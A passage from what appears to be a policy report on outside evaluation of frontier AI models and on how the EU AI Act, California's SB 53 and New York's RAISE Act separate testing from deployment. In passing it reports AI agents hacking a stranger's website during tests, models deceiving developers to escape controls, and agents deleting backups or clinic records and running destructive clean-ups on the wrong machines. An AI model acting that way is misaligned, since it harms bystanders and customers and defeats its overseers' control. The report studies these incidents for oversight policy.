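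| Who should hear serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, the government | A senior employee, then the board, and later the government as a last resort |

The choice of subjects would let outsiders examine internal deployment, which they have rarely been able to do. For example, during Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, an evaluator already on site could have run separate tests, then observed the following weeks of internal use.

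Evaluators need several sources of information because each has gaps. Staff know things that nobody has written down, and documents let evaluators check what staff tell them. Direct tests can show whether a safeguard works the way everyone believes it does. But staff may speak less freely when evaluators are listening, or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't access.

A fixed period is easier to plan, but evaluators may ignore a surprising finding if they have only two days left. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence because developers keep changing their models and monitors, so findings quickly become outdated. But evaluators who work beside the same people for a year may start to think like them. Evaluation organisations could rotate their staff, though each newcomer would have to learn the developer's systems. They could instead ask colleagues who work elsewhere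 to review the findings.

If the developer chooses when to invite evaluators, it may invite them only when it expects a good result. The public could then get too favourable an impression even if every report were accurate. A fixed schedule avoids this but gives the developer time to prepare for each visit. Food inspectors avoid that problem by arriving unannounced. This would be harder at an AI company, because evaluators would still need security vetting and a computer before they could start.

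A report every three months would come too late to inform some releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, so a quarterly report could have appeared after the decision it was most relevant to. Evaluators would tell the developer about problems sooner, but the public would not know before the launch whether the developer had fixed them. A report tied to each major release would give the public that information.

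The recommendations also don't let evaluators delay anything. Evaluators can take a serious concern to a senior employee and then to the board, so the result depends on how independent and well informed the board is. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, had learned of the intrusions, and what part the committee had played in overseeing work with independent auditors. A developer could turn an embedded assessment into a stage gate by promising not to release a model while the evaluators had an unresolved concern above an agreed level of severity.

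Charnock and colleagues want contracts to protect evaluators who test within the agreed limits or report serious wrongdoing. Korbak's dismissal suggests that the developer's own staff need protection too. The contract could name the employees who may talk to evaluators, list what they may share without approval, and require the developer to give written reasons if it punishes them for something they shared. Clear rules would also help the developer justify disciplining an employee who had broken one.

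### Wider access and minimum terms

Many evaluators will continue to work remotely. In January, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for testing models' dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, evaluators can send prompts and read replies but learn little about how the developer built the model. This might be enough for a minor update. At the middle level, they receive substantial information about the model and can see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. At the highest level, they can examine all of its internal workings and retrain it to see what it can do. Charnock and colleagues think this level might suit a model with a big jump in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the result.

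Deep access is of limited use to outside evaluators if they run out of time before their tests are working. Some evaluators have had less than a week, while other assessments have taken more than 20 working days.

The AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum terms for outside evaluations. Under its AEF-1 standard, evaluators need enough technical access to assess whatever they are reporting on. Its conditions for embedded assessments also cover independence. Evaluators should have the final say over their reports' contents, declare and address any conflicts of interest, and have no major business links with the developer. Their pay should not depend on what they find. METR's investigation at OpenAI appears to meet the payment condition, but it falls short on editorial control because OpenAI could remove non-public information even if its only objection was that the information was embarrassing.

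METR also wants AI companies to log cases in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR would prefer that independent researchers conduct these investigations, or at least review the company's work. The LessWrong commenter wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested legislation if companies would not agree.

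### Trade secrets, security and legal risk

Developers have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators sometimes test a version of a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, which criminals would want to steal. Even a model's next-word probabilities can help a rival work out how large the model is. Evaluators who visit several companies may also pass on ideas without meaning to. OpenAI considered part of one agent's name so sensitive that METR had to replace it with "[big]".

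Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than remote access. Evaluators use company laptops and can't take copies home, and the developer logs what they do. If they also have to wait before joining a competitor, they may be less of a risk to trade secrets than the developer's own employees, who can often move straight to a rival. This is a convincing answer to concerns about theft, but the safeguards can reduce independence. An evaluator who knows the developer will read their notes may not write down a suspicion until they can prove it.

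Assessments also take time, since the developer has to vet visitors and supply staff to help them. Standard contracts and a single coordinator for the visit would reduce the work. Finding enough evaluators may be harder, because a permanent team at one company takes skilled people away from testing models elsewhere.

Legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. An AI developer may reasonably worry that an evaluator's findings will be used as evidence against it. One option is an exit clause that would let the developer block publication, provided the evaluator could still say that the assessment took place. More developers might agree to assessments on those terms, but the public would see mostly favourable reports. Charnock and colleagues recommend instead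 that developers be allowed to redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

When assessments are voluntary, a developer that accepts them takes legal and reputational risks that a competitor can avoid by refusing. Strict terms make each assessment more credible, but fewer companies may agree to them. A law requiring all large developers to accept assessments would remove much of the advantage of refusing.

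## How AI laws separate testing from deployment

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to assess serious risks and report on them, but none of these laws requires every large developer to admit outside evaluators. Some of the assessment and reporting duties begin before a model has any users, while others begin only when the developer releases it. A developer may therefore be able to postpone some duties by presenting an early release as a test.

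### Two dividing lines in the EU

According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act applies to companies that place an AI system on the market or put it into service in the EU, and to companies that place a general-purpose model on the market there. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. A system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

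A company places a system or model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business, even if it doesn't charge, so a free beta can count. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a customer for first use, or starts using the system itself, for its intended purpose.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before these points, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A separate exemption covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this exemption is narrow. On that view, a company could claim it for a model that its scientists used only in experiments, but not if its programmers also used the model to write code for its products.

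### Testing on real people under Article 60

Article 60 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, sets rules for testing high-risk AI systems outside the laboratory in listed areas such as recruitment, education and policing. Suppose a company wants to test an applicant-ranking program on 3,000 people applying for real jobs. It must first send the national authority that supervises such products a plan setting out the test's objectives, methods, location, duration and participants. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company can generally treat the plan as approved.

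The test may last only as long as its objectives require, and no more than six months. The company can extend it by up to six months if it notifies the authority and explains why. Applicants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the program's decisions, in case one wrongly rejects an applicant.

In policing, a test can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. But neither the test nor its outcome may negatively affect the people involved, and the organisers must delete those people's data afterwards. London's ten facial recognition tests would have failed the first condition, because officers stopped and arrested people based on the alerts. The tests were also spread over two and a half years. The trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, which put only volunteers on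 its watchlist and lasted about a year, would have come much closer to complying.

An approved plan with a time limit makes it harder to extend a pilot without anyone noticing. But the company does not have to set a pass mark or say what result would stop it from selling the system, so it could follow Article 60 exactly and learn nothing that affected its decision. Article 60 also does not cover general-purpose agents attempting hacking challenges or researching medical spending. It would not have governed the tests that reached a software maintainer and Australia's Medicare portal in 2026, even if they had taken place in the EU.

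The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The National Law Review reported in July that these duties will now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a company can probably sell a recruitment program without meeting most of these duties, so it has less reason to seek approval for a formal test first.

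### When a general-purpose model reaches the market

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer places a general-purpose model on the market if, for example, it offers the model through a programming interface, builds it into a public chatbot, or lets customers copy it to their own computers. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that uses a new model to answer customers' complaints has therefore probably placed it on the market, while one whose mathematicians use it to check proofs probably has not.

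Some duties begin earlier. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

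Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Under the code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it places the model on the market. In some cases it can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later.

The code also says that independent outsiders should evaluate the model, as well as the developer's own staff. The developer can do without outsiders if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early but found no one qualified. The second exception could become important because few people have the necessary skills. After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access to the model. If those evaluators follow certain rules,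 the developer must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings.

For developers that sign it, the code contains the strongest requirement for outside evaluation in any of these laws. But the evaluators can't block a release, and the full report goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

### California's definition of "deploy"

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check what they say. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policies, because legislators risk acting too early on poor information or too late to prevent harm.

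Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

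A large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risks, the results of those assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by stating that in the report.

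A system card can serve as the report. If this rule had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google could not have released the model three weeks before publishing its model card. Calling the model "experimental" would have made no difference, because subscribers could use it for whatever they liked.

SB 53 also covers internal deployment, but with less public disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer reviews these risks when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choice, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. The public can't see these summaries. Legislators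 removed such assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### Promises that are hard to break

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework but does not specify how strict the framework must be. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also point out that what counts as breaking a framework is legally unclear.

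California fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, which may encourage them to promise less. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise not to release a model with a known universal jailbreak. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could receive one.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A good argument for this is that a fixed list of tests written in 2025 would have missed much of what agents did in 2026. But a report published on the day of release comes too late to act as a stage gate. Unlike a driverless car company, an AI developer does not need California's permission to move from testing to deployment.

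*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law also did not apply to the OpenAI hack, a serious incident in the law's first year, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An agent can therefore break into a stranger's website during a test without the developer having to tell the state.

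SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it would not have applied to Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, even if he had been warning it about a catastrophic risk.

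### New York's version

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The January bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "deploy" in the same words as SB 53, including the exclusion for development and evaluation. Its rules on frameworks and on reports at deployment are also similar.

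New York adds an earlier step. A large developer must register before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even if only its own staff will ever use the model, so it can't delay registration by calling a release a test. But the registration form covers the company's ownership and contact details, and nothing about the model's safety. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a large developer.

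Other differences matter more for a pilot. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, although the definition is equally narrow. They need the state office's agreement to summarise their internal risks less often than every three months. The office can also write new reporting rules, so it could ask for information about previews without new legislation. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November.

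### One model under three laws

A hypothetical large developer has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin. In February 2027, it finishes training a model, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its staff use the model for two months, mainly to write code for the company's products. In April, the developer gives the model to 50 partner companies, six of them in the EU, to find flaws in their software. In June, it lets everyone buy access.

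By February the developer should already have notified the European Commission, registered in New York, and published a framework that meets both states' rules.

| | Staff, February | 50 partners, April | Everyone, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Market duties may begin, because staff in Dublin use the model | Market duties apply, because some partners are in the EU | Same duties continue |
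| SB 53 | Framework covers internal use, with confidential summaries to the state | Public report due, unless access is mainly for development or evaluation | Public report due at the latest |
| RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |

The staff stage is the hardest to classify under EU law. The company has probably put a system into service in Dublin, and writing code for its products may be essential to a service it provides to others. If the company had limited the model to its staff in California, the Act would probably have had little effect beyond the early notification. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies unclear scope as one way internal systems can escape American and European rules.

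A two-month stage is realistic. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. But two months is shorter than the three months between summaries in California and New York. If the company sent one at the end of January, the next would be due at the end of April, when the partners would already have the model.

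Moving to general availability exposes by far the most people to the model but adds the fewest duties. If the developer published its report in April, it has to publish another in June only if it has substantially modified the model. None of the three laws requires the developer to show what it learned from the preview.

### Previews that fall outside

The developer could try to avoid a public report in April by telling its 50 partners that they are evaluating the model. Suppose one partner, a bank, spends ten hours answering questions about the model and 300 hours using it to fix the bank's software. That looks like ordinary use, but the developer may say that it gave the bank access to learn from all 310 hours. Neither state's law specifies how to identify the primary purpose of giving access.

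This problem could already have arisen. Project Glasswing's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview for its real purpose, and some had started several weeks before Anthropic published the system card. At least one outsider said he had tested GPT-5.6 for months before its public release. Whether this early access counted as deployment under SB 53 depends on why each developer gave it, which outsiders can't easily establish.

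A clearer rule would treat a model as deployed once recipients pay for it or rely on its output in their own work, even if the developer also hopes to learn from their use. An evaluator such as METR could still spend three weeks attacking a model without triggering a public report, but a bank's use of the model to rewrite its payment software would trigger one.

EU law has no primary-purpose exception, and its definition covers free access. But the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that its partners were helping to build a prototype. The developer could also leave out the six European companies. It would then probably not place the model on the EU market until June, although people in Europe could be harmed in April if a partner's agent attacked a website there.

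### Applying the human rights tests to a preview

Human rights law binds states rather than companies, so no developer has to meet the tests that British judges applied to the police in Bridges and in Thompson and Carlo. But those tests can be applied to AI companies by analogy, and they address whether there is a good reason to run a particular stage, which the AI laws largely ignore.

Foreseeability would require published rules on who can get access, what they can use the model for, and when the stage ends. Glasswing had no published condition for ending, and the GPT-5.6 preview had no published criteria for choosing partners. People who never use the model would also need some information, such as which outside websites a developer's agents may act on during a test.

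A developer concerned that such rules would help criminals pose as suitable partners has good reason to keep the details of its identity checks private, but that concern is a poor reason to hide which types of organisation can apply or when the preview ends.

Under a necessity requirement, the developer would have to explain what it can learn from a stage that it could not learn from a less risky test. Suppose it wants to know how often its safeguards interrupt legitimate security work, and the true rate is 5 per cent. If five partners made 200 requests each, the developer could estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. With 50 partners, the margin would fall to about 0.4 points, but the extra precision would rarely change a decision. Testing with five banks, however, would reveal little about how the safeguards treat hospital software. The developer could therefore justify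 adding partners that did different kinds of work, but not adding them just to get a larger sample.

The developer would have to justify the stage again each time it extended or enlarged the stage, as police should when they extend a pilot. The developer might reasonably say that it mainly aims to help partners fix their software, and that learning is secondary. In that case, it should call the stage a deployment and justify it by the benefits of fixing that software.

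Unlike passers-by in London, the partners agree to the terms and can leave, so the analogy is weaker for them. It is stronger for people whom the model's users or agents might harm, because nobody has asked for their consent.

### When a warning makes harm foreseeable

"Foreseeability" has a different meaning in negligence law, where courts consider whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen the harm and taken more care to prevent it. A developer that publishes clear rules for a preview can still run the preview negligently.

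Suppose a partner reports in May that the model deleted the partner's backups when asked to tidy up a server. The developer releases the model in June without fixing the fault, and in July the model deletes a clinic's appointment records. The partner's report makes it much harder for the developer to argue that nobody could have anticipated such an accident. The two accidents need not match exactly, because courts generally consider whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it happened. But an earlier complaint about an unrelated fault, such as rudeness, would do little to help the clinic's case.

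Courts have begun to consider foreseeability in claims about chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue a negligence claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge ruled that she had adequately alleged that the company created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing its product. The mother also relied on warnings from Google employees about a similar, earlier chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the companies had been negligent or how much those warnings mattered.

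Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the clinic would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim. Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* therefore overstates what the law does for an injured person when it describes the standard for catastrophic risk as a duty of care that courts and regulators can assess. That reading has some basis, since the legislators wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". SB 53 leaves negligence claims intact, and so does New York's law, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows. In such a claim, the clinic could use the developer's published framework and system card as evidence of what the developer knew and had promised to do.

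It would be risky for developers to avoid looking for warnings in order to protect themselves, because a court can also consider what a careful developer would have discovered. For example, users in India complained about Bing's chatbot on Microsoft's own forum, so the company could have known about the problem even if the responsible team had not read the posts.

A warning does not settle a claim either, because the developer may have fixed the fault, or the clinic may have ignored clear instructions to keep backups. OpenAI disclosed in its system card that GPT-5.6 Sol had once run a destructive clean-up on the wrong virtual machines. The disclosure is evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, but it also gave customers a chance to protect themselves. It would have helped a clinic's patients much less, because they had no reason to read the system card and may not have known that the clinic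 used the model.
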